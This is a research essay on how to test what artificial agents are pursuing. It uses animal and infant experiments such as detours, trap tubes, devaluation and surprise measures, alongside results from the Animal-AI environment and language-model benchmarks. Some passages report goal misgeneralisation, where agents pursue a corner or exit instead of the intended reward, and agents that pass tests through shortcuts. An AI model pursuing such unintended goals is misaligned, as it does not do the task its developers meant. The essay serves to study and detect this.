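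In the proposed experiment, an agent learns by reward to respond to cues. One copy trains briefly and an identical copy trains for much longer. The experimenter then sets the reward for one outcome to zero in a separate phase, or, if the agent understands language, tells it that the outcome is now worthless. The test gives no feedback. Schulz and Scheuber point out that an agent can solve so simple a task in many ways, so they add two further measurements. One is whether the agent has learned which outcome each response earns. The other is what happens when the experimenter silences the pathway inside the network that links cue to response. The two accounts predict different results for an agent that persists:

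| Test | Weak goal-directed control | Excessive habit |
|---|---|---|
| Brief or long training | Persists about equally after both | Persists only after long training |
| Which response earns which outcome | Poor knowledge | Intact knowledge |
| Silencing the cue-to-response pathway | Still persists | Stops working for the worthless outcome |

Schulz and Scheuber propose this approach but report no results from it. For language models, they put most weight on the silencing test, because a model trained on text about habits might reproduce the excessive-habit results of the other two tests from that text. A trial-and-error learner has no such training, so its behaviour would be stronger evidence. But nobody can ask it which response earns which outcome, so the experimenter would have to infer this from the predictions of its world model, if it has one, or from its internal activity.

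Silencing also requires an agent whose habitual and goal-directed parts are separate, and most networks aren't divided this way. Even a network trained by a model-free method may contain something that works like planning. Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, built an agent with one controller for habits, another for goals and a third component that weighs their outputs, so switching off the habits would be easy. But the agent runs on a language model, and its habits come from a list of 571 that the designers compiled from studies of people, so silencing them would reveal only what the designers had put in.

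Han and colleagues' agent is a better candidate, because it learned both its habitual and its goal-directed intentions by trial and error. An experimenter could remove the habitual intention from the average and see whether heavily trained agents then took the right-hand exit. The result would need careful interpretation. The agent's training penalises any difference between the two intentions, so after 320,000 steps of going left, the goal-directed intention may have absorbed some of the habit.

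## Can the agent reach the same end by another route?

Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet, they press against the card and never go round its edge. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James contrasted the filings with Romeo, who climbs over or goes round any wall that separates him from Juliet. Romeo keeps the same end and changes his path to suit the obstacles, whereas the filings follow a fixed path that reaches the magnet only if nothing happens to block it.

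A detour task blocks the direct path to an outcome and checks whether the agent finds an indirect one, whereas a devaluation test spoils the outcome and checks whether the agent stops. The maze-running mouse already does something like a detour task, since it takes a different route in every maze and usually ends up at the cheese or in the corner. Its detours alone could not show which of these it was pursuing, and a test for goal misgeneralisation had to separate the two. The mouse had also met walls in 100,000 training mazes, and a detour is stronger evidence of a goal when the agent has never met that kind of obstacle before.

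### Round the fence

Some of the earliest experiments on animal minds used barriers that the animal could see through. Kabadayi, Bobrowicz and Osvath (2017), in *The detour paradigm in animal cognition*, describe how Leonard Hobhouse let dogs see their owner through a window, but the dogs had to turn away and use the door to reach him. Edward Thorndike put wire or glass between chickens or fish and the place they wanted to reach. Both argued that an animal that goes round such a barrier is not acting on innate tendencies alone, because those would take it straight towards what it can see.

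Wolfgang Köhler repeated the test about a decade later with chimpanzees, dogs and chickens, and found that failure is harder to interpret than success. *Detour Behavior of Mice Trained with Transparent, Semitransparent and Opaque Barriers* recounts how a dog struggled to get round a small wire fence when food lay directly behind it. The dog kept pushing against the wire, although it could see the whole way round. Köhler blamed "the very nearness" of the food. Later studies support this, and *Companion Cats Show No Effect of Trial-and-Error Learning Compared to Dogs* notes that dogs and chickens find the detour easier when the food is further from the barrier. Dogs and cats also do better with an opaque barrier than with a transparent one. An animal can thus know the way round and want the food badly, yet fail because it cannot resist heading straight for it. Psychologists call the ability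 to resist such an impulse inhibition.

The transparent cylinder task tests inhibition in animals that have already learned the detour. *Repeatability and heritability of inhibitory control performance in wild toutouwai* used it with 45 wild toutouwai, a New Zealand songbird. Each bird first learned to take a mealworm from the middle of a short plastic tube, wrapped in black tape, by going in through an open end. The researchers then removed the tape. A white barrier made the bird approach the side of the tube, where it could see the worm through the plastic but not reach it. Because the bird had already learned to use the ends, pecking at the plastic was more likely to be a failure of inhibition than ignorance of the route.

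None of this shows whether an animal that succeeds has worked out a route or just tried its next-favourite one. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik distinguished the two with a maze that had three paths to food. The first was the shortest, the second was a loop that rejoined the first partway along, and the third was a longer loop that joined it just before the food. The rats learned to prefer the paths in that order. When the experimenters blocked the first path near its start, the rats backed out and took the second. When the experimenters blocked the stretch shared by the first two paths, most rats backed out and went straight to the third. A rat with only a stored ranking of paths would have tried the second and run into the same block.

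To pass this test, an artificial agent must be able to see or remember the block after it backs out. If it sees only what is in front of it and has no memory, it will take the first path again, and we would learn nothing about its goal from that failure. The maze mouse would not have this problem, because it sees the whole maze at every step.

### Strings and traps

In a means-end task, the subject must act on one object to get another. The classic version for birds is string pulling, in which food hangs from a perch on a string. The bird pulls up a length of string with its beak, holds it down with a foot and pulls again. Experimenters often add a second string with nothing attached, or one that lies near the food but isn't tied to it. A bird that pulls whichever string ends closest to the food will fail when the strings cross or when the nearest one is broken.

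Tests with crossed and broken strings do not rule out step-by-step learning, because each successful pull brings the food a little closer, which may be enough to make the bird pull again. Alex Taylor and colleagues tested this in 2010 by preventing New Caledonian crows from seeing the food get closer, and the crows did much worse. The result counts against the idea that the crows had planned the whole sequence, though they may have wanted the food throughout.

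In the trap-tube task, food lies in a transparent tube beside a trap, a hole with a closed cup beneath it. The subject has to push the food out with a stick without dropping it into the trap. The first subjects were capuchin monkeys. When the trap is in the middle, a monkey can succeed by always inserting the stick at the end farther from the food, ignoring the trap. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* describes how experimenters ruled out this strategy with chimpanzees by putting the food in the middle and the trap to one side. But the chimpanzees could still have been following another rule, "push the food away from the trap".

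Daniel Povinelli tested for that rule by turning the tube over, so that the trap was on top and food could not fall into it. Chimpanzees tended to push the food away from the trap anyway. For a time this looked like good evidence that they did not understand what the trap did. Then in 2005 Silva and colleagues found that adult humans also avoid an inverted trap, although people know that food does not fall upwards. A subject loses nothing by avoiding a harmless trap, so it has no reason to stop even if it understands how the trap works.

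A better control pairs a working trap with one that looks much the same but does not work. In *Inhibitory Control, but Not Prolonged Object-Related Experience Appears to Affect Physical Problem-Solving*, researchers gave pet dogs a tube with one of these traps on each side, which the dogs could tilt either way by pulling a handle. A dog that merely avoids traps has no basis for choosing between the two sides. Each dog had 50 trials, enough to distinguish a real preference from luck.

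The apparatus can also hide what an animal knows. Great apes did better when experimenters widened the tube, which gave them more ways to use the stick. Parrots have failed most versions, but *Recent developments in parrot cognition* says habits such as always choosing one side may mask some understanding. *Modifications to the Aesop's Fable Paradigm Change New Caledonian Crow Performances* lists this sensitivity to small changes as one of the main problems with the task.

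All of these controls test what the subject understands. A chimpanzee that pushes food towards itself and away from a trap may be following a rule about traps or may grasp how gravity works. In either case nobody doubts that it wants to eat, whereas an artificial agent's goal can itself be in doubt.

### A laboratory for artificial animals

Researchers at Cambridge, Imperial College London and elsewhere have rebuilt many of these experiments in simulation. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version of their platform, first released in 2019. The agent is a ball that sees a walled arena from its own point of view. It can turn and move forwards or backwards, and it gains reward by touching green or yellow spheres that stand for food. Touching a red zone ends the episode with a penalty.

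The platform comes with 900 test tasks, divided into ten levels that each have 30 tasks in three variants. The third level has food behind obstacles, some transparent. The tenth includes a version of the trap tube, in which pushing one block knocks the food into a red zone and pushing another does not. It also includes a counterpart of string pulling, in which the agent must use a U-shaped block to drag food out of a red zone.

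The first agents to face these tasks were entries in a 2019 competition, whose developers knew the arena and its objects but not the tests. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) compared 30 of these agents with 52 children aged 6 to 10 on 40 of the tasks. The children had twice as long, to allow for their slower reactions. On a scale where 1 is the maximum score, the children averaged 0.61 and the agents 0.34. The two groups did about equally well at fetching food in the open and at simple choices, but the agents did much worse at detours and at finding hidden food. Both groups did badly at using tools.

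The researchers suspected that the agents relied on shortcuts. The clearest evidence is that the agents' scores in a simple food task changed sharply when the walls, floor and ceiling had unusual colours. The evidence from mazes is weaker. Two mazes differed only in where the agent and the food were, and the researchers compared scores in each with scores in a third maze. One difference was just significant (p = 0.031) and the other fell just short of significance (p = 0.054). These p-values are too close to show that the change of position mattered.

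These results are from the agents of 2019. In the 2025 paper, Voudouris and colleagues trained two newer agents for 25 million steps each. One used PPO, the method used to train the maze mouse, and the other was Dreamer-v3, which learns a world model. Dreamer-v3 beat chance on four of the ten levels and would have come 25th out of 64 in the original competition. The PPO agent would have come 61st, one place below an agent that acted at random.

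That ranking is weak evidence of what PPO can learn, because the two best agents in the competition, Trrrrr and ironbar, were also versions of PPO. Their developers had designed their own training programmes, and Trrrrr had trained for 70 million steps. The later agents had trained on one variant of each task, so they had already met a third of their 900 tests and could have passed those with a memorised route.

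Voudouris and colleagues also built a simpler means-end task, in which the agent has to press a button and then collect the food that appears nearby. They trained some agents only on the full task. Others began training right in front of the button, where they were likely to press it by accident, and their starting points were moved further away in stages. After two million steps, Dreamer-v3 could do the task with either kind of training but did better with the staged version. PPO did not clearly beat chance with either. An agent that rarely presses the button has little opportunity to learn that doing so leads to food, so its failure is not good evidence about what it would pursue if it had learned this.

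Wenke, Saunders and colleagues (2019), in *Reasoning and Generalization in RL*, found a starker version of this in a simulated trap tube. Their agent saw a 12-by-12 grid from above and had 50 steps to grasp a tool, push food out of a tube and reach the food. It was rewarded only for reaching the food. Plain PPO never solved the task in five training runs. With a curiosity bonus, an extra reward for outcomes the agent had failed to predict, the agent solved the task in all five runs, after about 102,000 episodes on average.

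The successful agents had learned very little that carried over to new tasks. Each had trained on a single layout, where one fixed sequence of moves is enough. The agents failed every task in which Wenke and colleagues changed the layout, the colours or the appearance of the tool. The researchers then trained new agents on tasks that combined all three kinds of change. These agents solved about 24 per cent of such tasks, but only 2 per cent of tasks with a new layout alone and none with new colours alone. A person who understood the tube would find the simpler changes easier, so the agents had probably learned routines suited to the combined changes they trained on.

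More recent work has included a control in which the means is useless. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through grids presented as text. In one grid, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the model fetched the key it needed in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs. Of the moves that did not follow a shortest path to the goal, 75 per cent were towards the key.

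The model therefore treats the key mostly as a means, but the key still affects its behavior somewhat apart from that use. By contrast, the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on keys and chests went out of its way for keys it could not use. A language model has been trained on a lot of text about keys and doors, so its success does not show that an agent trained only by trial and error would do the same. The control, however, would work for either kind of agent. In the button task, for example, an experimenter could put food in plain view and see whether the agent still goes to the button first.

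### Cannot, will not, or cannot hold back

Most of these tasks measure ability on the assumption that the motive is present. In animal experiments this is usually reasonable, since the experimenter can withhold food beforehand and watch the animal eat whatever it obtains. Designers of artificial versions have tried to justify the same assumption. *Articulated Animal AI* (Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz, 2024), a version with a four-legged agent, includes basic food retrieval partly to make sure that agents "have the same motivation as animals" in later tests. Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues likewise excluded competition entries that failed half of the simplest food tasks. But this rule does not distinguish an agent that fails to fetch food because it steers badly from one that fails because it is heading for something else.

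The Animal-AI Environment also simulates hunger by deducting points evenly at each step, for a total of 1 point over a full episode. As in Brown and Young's mazes, this gives the agent a reason to end the episode in addition to its reason to reach the object, but here the distortion is smaller. If a green sphere is worth 1 point and ends the episode, an agent that reaches it halfway through scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while one that never reaches it scores −1. Of this 1.5-point difference, 1 point comes from the food and 0.5 from stopping early. An experimenter can also turn the deduction off.

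Even so, a failed detour has several possible explanations. An agent that stops at a transparent wall with food just behind it may lack the skill to find the way round. It may have the skill, but respond so strongly to visible food that it keeps pushing forward, like Köhler's dog. Or it may have no interest in food and have stopped for some other reason. In the second case, a stronger attraction to the food makes failure more likely, so an agent that fails could even have a strong goal.

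A few comparisons would help explain why an agent fails to go round a transparent wall to reach food. If it goes round an opaque wall but not a transparent one, it has the skill to make the detour, but seeing the food interferes. If it goes round neither but takes the food when there is no wall, it probably lacks that skill. If it ignores food in the open but goes round the same wall to reach some other object, food is not its goal.

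An agent can also succeed without representing a route. Voudouris and colleagues wrote a simple program that steers towards any food it detects. When it gets stuck, it moves forwards and to a randomly chosen side until it is moving freely again. This program could get round a short wall, and it would have come 27th in the competition, just behind Dreamer-v3. A longer wall, or a U-shaped one with the agent inside, would stop it, because the agent would have to move away from the food before it could approach it.

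The competition winner, Trrrrr, sought out ramps because its developers had rewarded it for moving upwards as well as for collecting food. An observer who watched it climb a ramp and take the food at the top might conclude that it had climbed to get the food. A ramp with no food on it would have tested this.

Training can also turn problem-solving into a routine. An agent that has gone around the same fence a thousand times no longer needs to represent what is behind it. Experimenters can guard against this in behavioural tests by using a new obstacle and counting only the first attempt. Researchers have also looked for plans directly inside networks that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

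### Estimating ability separately

Each comparison with the transparent wall changes only one demand. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) turns this reasoning into a statistical method. Suppose an agent fails to find food that has rolled behind a wall. It may not know that hidden objects still exist, it may have forgotten where the food went, or it may be unable to get there. If the same agent passes other tasks that need only memory or only navigation, the most likely explanation is that it does not know hidden objects still exist.

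To do this for many tasks at once, Burden and colleagues describe each task by its demands and each agent by its abilities. In a simplified form, their model for fetching visible food is

P(success) = σ(navigation ability − difficulty of the route) × σ(visual ability − difficulty of seeing the food), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

The model multiplies the two terms, one for navigation and one for vision, because an agent that cannot navigate will fail however well it sees. For example, suppose an agent has a navigation ability of 2.5 and a visual ability of 0.9. If the route has a difficulty of 1.5 and the food a difficulty of 0.4, the agent succeeds with probability 0.73 × 0.62, or 0.45. If the route's difficulty rises to 4.5, the probability drops to about 0.07. The full model also includes a preference for left or right and an allowance for noise. Bayesian inference then uses a record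 of successes and failures to estimate the abilities that best explain it.

Burden and colleagues first applied the method to 68 competition entries and 69 simple tasks. One entry, Juohmaru, succeeded in 54 per cent of tasks and failed more often as the food got smaller or further away. The method estimated its abilities as middling. Another, sparklemotion, succeeded in 36 per cent, but its failures did not follow task difficulty, so the method estimated lower abilities and more noise. For entries with success rates between 20 and 70 per cent, the inferred abilities predicted results on new tasks better than their average scores did.

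Nobody knew the true abilities of those agents, so the researchers also tested the method on invented ones. One team simulated the results of 30 agents on tests of hidden objects, and another tried to work out from those results what each agent could do. The second team described about 75 per cent of the agents correctly. It was especially good at spotting those that understood hidden objects but had one specific weakness, such as poor navigation. It missed the agents the first team called "fraudsters", which used tricks such as going to the place where the food was last visible. It also misjudged an agent that could find hidden objects only under cups, because the model did not include the type of task.

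That last mistake matters for inferring goals because the model also leaves out what the agent is pursuing. A skilled agent that pursues something other than food will therefore appear clumsy, short-sighted or erratic. A researcher could account for this by adding a preference for each kind of object, since the method already includes one disposition that is not an ability, the preference for left or right. Tasks with the same obstacles but different objects behind them would then provide evidence to separate skill from preference.

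Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, address the other half of the problem. They measure an agent's abilities first, and then ask how fully the agent uses them:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (best score its abilities allow − random score)

A value of 1 means the agent does as well as it can, even if that is not very well, and a value of 0 means it does no better than chance.

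In the experiment, eight language models had to stack simulated blocks. In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but the measurements are noisy, so a good estimate requires several. Suppose the blocks are 6, 7, 9 and 10 cm high. A random pair averages 16 cm. If a model can measure well enough to average 18.8 cm but its towers average 17.4 cm, its goal-directedness is (17.4 − 16) / (18.8 − 16), or 0.5.

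Everitt and colleagues tested how well each model could measure by giving it that job alone. They then simulated 10,000 towers built with errors of the same size. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once before moving on. Most of the models, which have since been superseded, were not fully goal-directed.

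The measure can distinguish between models when the task score alone would not. On a task of planning and then building two towers, no model was perfect, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4o was nearly flawless when building was its only task, but it did no better than the others on the whole task, so its goal-directedness was lower.

The method assumes that a model tries harder on the short subtasks than on the long task. If it makes little effort on both, the method will underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues test only how far a model pursues the goal in its instructions. A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing another aim, such as keeping its answers short, which its developers may have trained it to do.

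A trial-and-error learner poses a more basic problem. Nobody can instruct it to do the subtask, so any test of its ability also depends on what it wants. One option is to measure ability where the candidate goals coincide and motivation where they conflict. The maze mouse's ability could be measured in mazes with the cheese in the corner, where it should do its best whether it wants the cheese or the corner. Suppose it reaches the corner in 95 per cent of those mazes, and random movement would succeed in 5 per cent. In the mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner diverged, it reached the cheese 71 per cent of the time, so its goal-directedness towards the cheese would be (0.71 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05), or 0.73.

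Only the 71 per cent comes from the real experiment. The calculation also assumes that the mouse can navigate to other parts of the maze as well as it can to the corner. If training made it better at reaching the corner than other places, 0.73 would understate how strongly it pursues the cheese. Measuring how quickly the mouse learns to reach the cheese elsewhere, which is Shah and colleagues' criterion for capability, would help to check this assumption.

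## What can an agent's surprise reveal about its goals?

Young infants cannot walk round a fence or push food out of a tube, so psychologists often measure how long they look at things instead. In a violation-of-expectation test, an infant watches the same kind of event several times, then sees one event that fits a particular expectation and another that breaks it. Researchers infer that infants had the expectation if the infants look longer, on average, at the event that breaks it.

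Measuring surprise requires no skilled action, which makes it attractive for AI agents that might fail a detour task because they lack the skill. But the goals it reveals usually belong to someone other than the subject.

### A hand and a circle

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) describes two experiments that much of the later work builds on. In 1998 Amanda Woodward showed infants aged five and nine months a hand that repeatedly reached for a ball on the left and ignored a bear on the right. She then swapped the toys. The infants looked longer when the hand reached left again, this time for the bear, than when it reached right for the ball. Reaching left was the more familiar movement, so infants who responded only to new movements would have looked longer at the reach to the right. They seem to have expected the hand to go for the ball wherever it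 was.

In 1995, György Gergely and colleagues tested whether 12-month-olds expect efficient movement. The infants repeatedly saw a small circle jump over an obstacle to reach a big circle. The experimenters then removed the obstacle, and the small circle either jumped as before or went straight across. The infants looked longer at the jump, although they had already seen it many times. Infants who had seen the circle move inefficiently from the start formed no such expectation, so a liking for jumps alone does not explain the longer looking.

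Both experiments show which goals infants attribute to others. An infant with no interest in the ball may still expect the hand to take it, so a preference test would be a better way to find out which toy the infant wants. Researchers also disagree about how much the attribution involves. According to *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), infants expect agents to have goals and pursue them efficiently, but it is less clear whether infants reason about mental states at all.

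### The same videos for infants and networks

Gandhi and colleagues turned such experiments into the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, a set of silent animations in which simple shapes move around a grid seen from above. Each episode has eight familiarisation videos followed by a test. For *Commonsense Psychology in Human Infants and Machines* (2023), Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues showed six of the benchmark's tasks to 11-month-olds over Zoom. Parents kept their eyes closed, and the experimenter who recorded the infants' looking did not know which video was playing. The last frame of each video stayed on the screen until a minute had passed or the infant had looked away for two seconds.

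Infants showed the expected surprise in two tasks. They looked longer when an agent went to a new object after the two objects had swapped places (p = 0.049), and when an agent that had moved efficiently took a needlessly long path (p = 0.008). The first result only just passes the usual threshold, and with six tests the chance of at least one false positive is roughly one in four. However, an earlier experiment by the same team, with 24 infants per task, had found both effects, which makes the first result more convincing.

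In the other four tasks, Stojnić and colleagues found no significant difference in looking time:

- After one agent had repeatedly chosen the same object, either that agent or a newcomer went to the other object. The newcomer's choice should be less surprising.
- An agent went to its less preferred object, either when a wall blocked the preferred one or when both were within reach. The choice should be less surprising when there is a wall.
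- An agent that had taken needless detours from the start either continued to do so or began to move efficiently. Earlier studies disagreed about what infants would expect.
- An agent that had used a key to remove a barrier either fetched the key when nothing was in the way or went straight to the object. Fetching the key should be more surprising.

Earlier experiments had found that infants succeed at similar tasks. For example, 12-month-olds understood that someone was pulling a cloth to get a toy lying on it. Stojnić and colleagues defend these findings by pointing to differences in the new videos. The newcomer appeared in only one of the two test videos, so its novelty may have drawn the infants' attention, whereas earlier studies showed the new person in both. The walls moved between familiarisation and test, so infants may have thought they were seeing a different place. The infants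 had also never used the key, while earlier studies used familiar tools or let infants try the tool first.

These explanations are plausible and easy to test, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results. If they are right, the method also has a weakness, because a newcomer can lengthen looking times without violating any expectation. And with fewer than 50 infants per task, the experiment could easily have missed a weak effect.

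Stojnić and colleagues gave the same tasks to three neural networks trained on thousands of simpler videos from the benchmark, all with expected outcomes. They measured each network's surprise as its largest error in predicting any frame of the test. None of the networks expected the agent to follow its preferred object to a new place, and one expected it to return to the old location. Overall, the three networks matched the infants' results less well than a hypothetical model that was never surprised. The infants themselves showed no clear surprise in most of the tasks, so this result is not as bad as it sounds.

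Later models did better on the full benchmark. The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which a model was more surprised by the event that was meant to be surprising. Guessing would score 50%.

| Event meant to be surprising | First three networks | Video transformer | Graph network | Inverse-planning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent goes to a new object in the familiar place | 26.3–48.3 | 80.8 | 48.5 | 99.7 |
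| Familiar agent, not a newcomer, makes a new choice | 48.2–50.3 | 49.2 | 74.9 | 99.2 |
| Agent changes its choice with both objects in reach | 74.0–81.6 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 99.7 |
| Agent repeats a detour after its path has cleared | 92.8–99.2 | 97.5 | 98.1 | 94.9 |
| Efficient agent, not a wasteful one, takes a detour | 50.1–73.8 | 34.1 | 85.7 | 96.6 |
| Agent fetches a key it does not need | 67.0–79.9 | 84.7 | 71.5 | 98.5 |

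A model can score well on a task it understands poorly. Hein and Diepold (2023), in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions*, built the video transformer and examined its mistakes. In the task with a key, it often predicted that the agent would reach the key on its first step, even though the key was usually far away. In the training videos, the key had always been next to the agent. The model also tended to predict that the barrier would disappear near the end of an episode, whether or not the agent had used the key.

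A network can also pass the blocked-object task without learning which object the agent prefers. If it has learned only that agents move to objects they can reach, its prediction will be more certain when one object is in reach than when two are, so its error will tend to be larger with two. Stojnić and colleagues suspect that this explains the apparent success of one of the first networks.

*Neural Reasoning About Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling, 2023) introduced the graph network, which receives each object's position, colour and shape instead of raw video. The network could often tell whether a familiar agent or a newcomer was making the new choice, but it performed at chance when the preferred object moved to a new place. One possible reason is that the familiarisation videos for that task always show the preferred object in roughly the same place,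 so a model can learn the place instead of the object.

*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) presents an inverse-planning model, which calculates which goal would make an agent's movements sensible. The model receives exact positions instead of video, and its designers built in the assumptions that agents have preferences and usually move efficiently. Its scores show that these assumptions are enough to solve the benchmark, but not that a network could learn them by watching agents. The model also differs from infants, since it distinguishes events that 11-month-olds did not reliably distinguish.

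These models are all small and trained for this one benchmark, so their failures are weak evidence of what larger systems can do now. Each model watches another agent, as the infant does. A perfect score would show that the model can infer that agent's goal, but not whether the model has a goal of its own.

### Surprise as prediction error

If an agent has a world model, an experimenter can measure its surprise directly. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, trained a model that turns each image into a summary of 192 numbers. It then predicts the next summary from recent ones and the agent's action. The error it learns to reduce is

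error = ‖predicted summary − actual summary‖²

The error is the sum of the squared differences between the numbers the model predicts and the numbers the next image gives. Suppose the summary has just two numbers, and the model predicts (0.5, 0.2). If the next image gives (0.6, 0.2), the error is 0.1² + 0² = 0.01. If the object has jumped across the room and the image gives (−0.7, 0.9), the error is 1.2² + 0.7² = 1.93.

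Maes and colleagues tested this in three simulated settings: a dot moving between two rooms, a dot pushing a T-shaped block, and a robot arm lifting a cube. Partway through an episode, they either moved something to a random position or changed an object's colour. Moving things raised the error significantly in all three settings. Changing the colour raised it less, and not significantly. They concluded that the model is more sensitive to changes in physics than to changes in appearance.

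Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) retested this in *Two Actions from One State*, using 100 matched events in each setting, and found a smaller difference. In the two-room setting, the average error was 0.07 in normal steps, 1.55 after a colour change and 2.06 after a jump. The jump still produced the larger error, but the harmless colour change also raised the error more than twentyfold. The gap was wider in the other two settings, where the errors after a colour change and a jump were 0.77 and 1.94 for the block, and 0.60 and 1.12 for the cube.

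Wu and colleagues also trained a version that had seen the results of two different actions from the same starting point. In the two-room setting, this version's error was 7.5 times as large for a jump as for a colour change, compared with 1.3 times for the original model. How strongly a model reacts to appearance therefore depends on its training data. In a sense, a large error after a colour change is appropriate, because objects in ordinary training episodes neither change colour nor jump across the room. But a large error alone does not show which kind of expectation the event has broken.

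### Is the error where the violation is?

An average over a whole video can also be misleading, because the error may come from somewhere else in the picture. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, examined models that learn from ordinary video, some of it recorded by cameras on children's heads. They used pairs of videos that are the same except that something physically impossible happens in one of them:

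surprise score = error on the impossible video − error on the possible one

A positive score counts as correct. Xu and Cai calculated the score both over everything the model predicted and over only the parts of the picture and moments where the two videos differ. In one pair, the score was −0.017 overall but 0.069 where the violation occurred, so the average hid a correct response. In another pair, the overall score was slightly positive but the local score was negative, so the model got the right answer because of errors in an irrelevant part of the picture.

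For one model, the overall and local scores disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs (28.7 per cent). This is weak evidence, because two scores that are no better than guessing will often disagree. The model was at an early stage of training, and it was right on only 44 per cent of pairs by the overall score and 47 per cent by the local one. A different model provides stronger evidence. On tests of whether objects move continuously, it was right about 80 per cent of the time by the overall score but only 54 per cent by the local one, so most of its apparent knowledge of continuity came from elsewhere in the picture or from other moments.

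The local score can mislead too. In one example, three models had a larger error on the possible video, in the same place where the violation occurred in the impossible one. Xu and Cai suggest that the possible video contained a moving object that was missing from the impossible one, and that a moving object may be harder to predict than an empty space.

Research on infants has had a similar problem. Xu and Cai cite an experiment in which infants' looking at particular regions of a scene revealed a sensitivity that their total looking time did not. Defenders of the infant findings can therefore also respond to null results by arguing that total looking time may be too coarse a measure, but the experiment does not show that a finer measure would reveal the missing effects.

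### An agent can predict without caring

None of these errors measure what an agent wants. Maes and colleagues trained their model on recordings of images and actions, with no reward and no task. To make the agent act, they give it a picture of the situation they want, and a search procedure looks for actions whose predicted result is close to that picture. A different picture would change what the agent does, but the model's prediction for any given action would stay the same, and so would its error if an object jumped across the room.

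An agent can also pursue a goal without predicting what it will see next, and so without being surprised when a prediction fails. The maze-running mouse often pursues the cheese, but it has no trained world model to predict the next image.

Prediction error also doesn't show whether an outcome was better or worse than the agent expected. An agent that suddenly finds itself next to its target may have as large an error as one that suddenly finds itself far away. To learn about the agent's goals, an experimenter needs a measure that distinguishes these cases.

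### Lettuce instead of banana

In 1928 the psychologist Otto Tinklepaugh tested monkeys by hiding a piece of banana under one of two cups while they watched, then secretly replacing it with lettuce. When a monkey was free to choose, it lifted the correct cup, but often left the lettuce and searched around the cup as if for the missing banana. Sometimes it shrieked at the people watching. Monkeys that had seen lettuce hidden usually took it and ate it.

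The monkeys were otherwise willing to eat lettuce, and only the food they had seen hidden changed, so their refusal depended on what they expected to find. Their searching suggests that they remembered a particular food, and their refusal suggests that they preferred it to lettuce. Looking time alone would have shown at most that they had noticed the switch.

Leo Crespi found a related effect in rats in 1942. Rats ran down an alley for different amounts of food, and Crespi then gave them all 16 small pellets. Rats used to getting more than 16 pellets soon ran more slowly than rats that had always received 16, while rats used to getting fewer ran faster. Later experimenters reproduced the slowdown more reliably than the speed-up.

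Adjusting to a smaller meal doesn't fully explain the slowdown. Suppose a rat's speed depends on a stored value for the alley, which starts at 64 pellets and moves a tenth of the remaining distance towards 16 on each run. The value is about 33 after 10 runs and about 18 after 30. It never drops below 16, so this rat would never run more slowly than one that had always received 16 pellets. Crespi's rats did run more slowly than rats that had always received 16, which suggests that the comparison with earlier meals made the smaller meal less attractive.

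### A swap in numbers

Many trial-and-error learners already calculate something that distinguishes good surprises from bad ones. The reward-prediction error compares what a step brings with what the critic had estimated:

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(state)

Here r is the reward for the step, V is the critic's estimate of future reward, and γ is the discount. A positive δ means things are going better than the critic estimated, and a negative δ means worse.

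Suppose a simulated agent sees food go into a box, walks over and opens it. During training, eating a banana or an orange earned a reward of 10, and eating lettuce earned 2. Opening the box earns nothing, and on the next step the agent eats whatever is inside. The discount is 0.99 per step. V is therefore 10 once the agent sees a banana in the open box, and 0.99 × 10, or 9.9, when it stands at the closed box after seeing a banana go in.

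If the box contains the banana, δ is 0 + 0.99 × 10 − 9.9 = 0. If it contains lettuce, δ is 0 + 0.99 × 2 − 9.9 = −7.92. Other swaps show how this differs from the error of a world model that accurately predicts the contents of the box:

| Food that went in | Food found | World model's error | Reward-prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | Banana | Near zero | 0 |
| Banana | Lettuce | Large | −7.92 |
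| Lettuce | Banana | Equally large | +7.92 |
| Banana | Orange | Large | 0 |

The world model's error is the same size whether lettuce replaces banana or banana replaces lettuce, because the distance between two summaries is the same in both directions, but the critic's reward-prediction error changes sign. Replacing the banana with an orange produces a world-model error but no negative reward-prediction error. An experimenter who used only the switch from banana to lettuce could not tell whether an agent was reacting to the change or to the loss.

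The calculation assumes that the agent remembers which food went into the box. To an agent without memory, a closed box looks the same whichever food is inside. If half of the boxes in training held bananas and half held lettuce, its critic would value every closed box at 0.99 × 6, or 5.94. Finding lettuce would then give a δ of −3.96 even when the agent had just seen lettuce go in. The test should therefore compare reactions to finding the same food after different foods were seen going in, as Tinklepaugh did. The agent should also have seen the foods in training, because a critic's estimate for a picture it has never seen may be arbitrary.

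Even a clean result has limited value when the critic's estimates match the training reward. The experimenter already knew that bananas earned more than lettuce, so a negative δ mostly confirms that the critic learned this. The result is more informative when the critic's estimates depart from the reward, as they did for the wall in CoinRun. But the actor in that game did not pursue what the critic rated highly, so a negative δ is not necessarily evidence of what the agent is pursuing.

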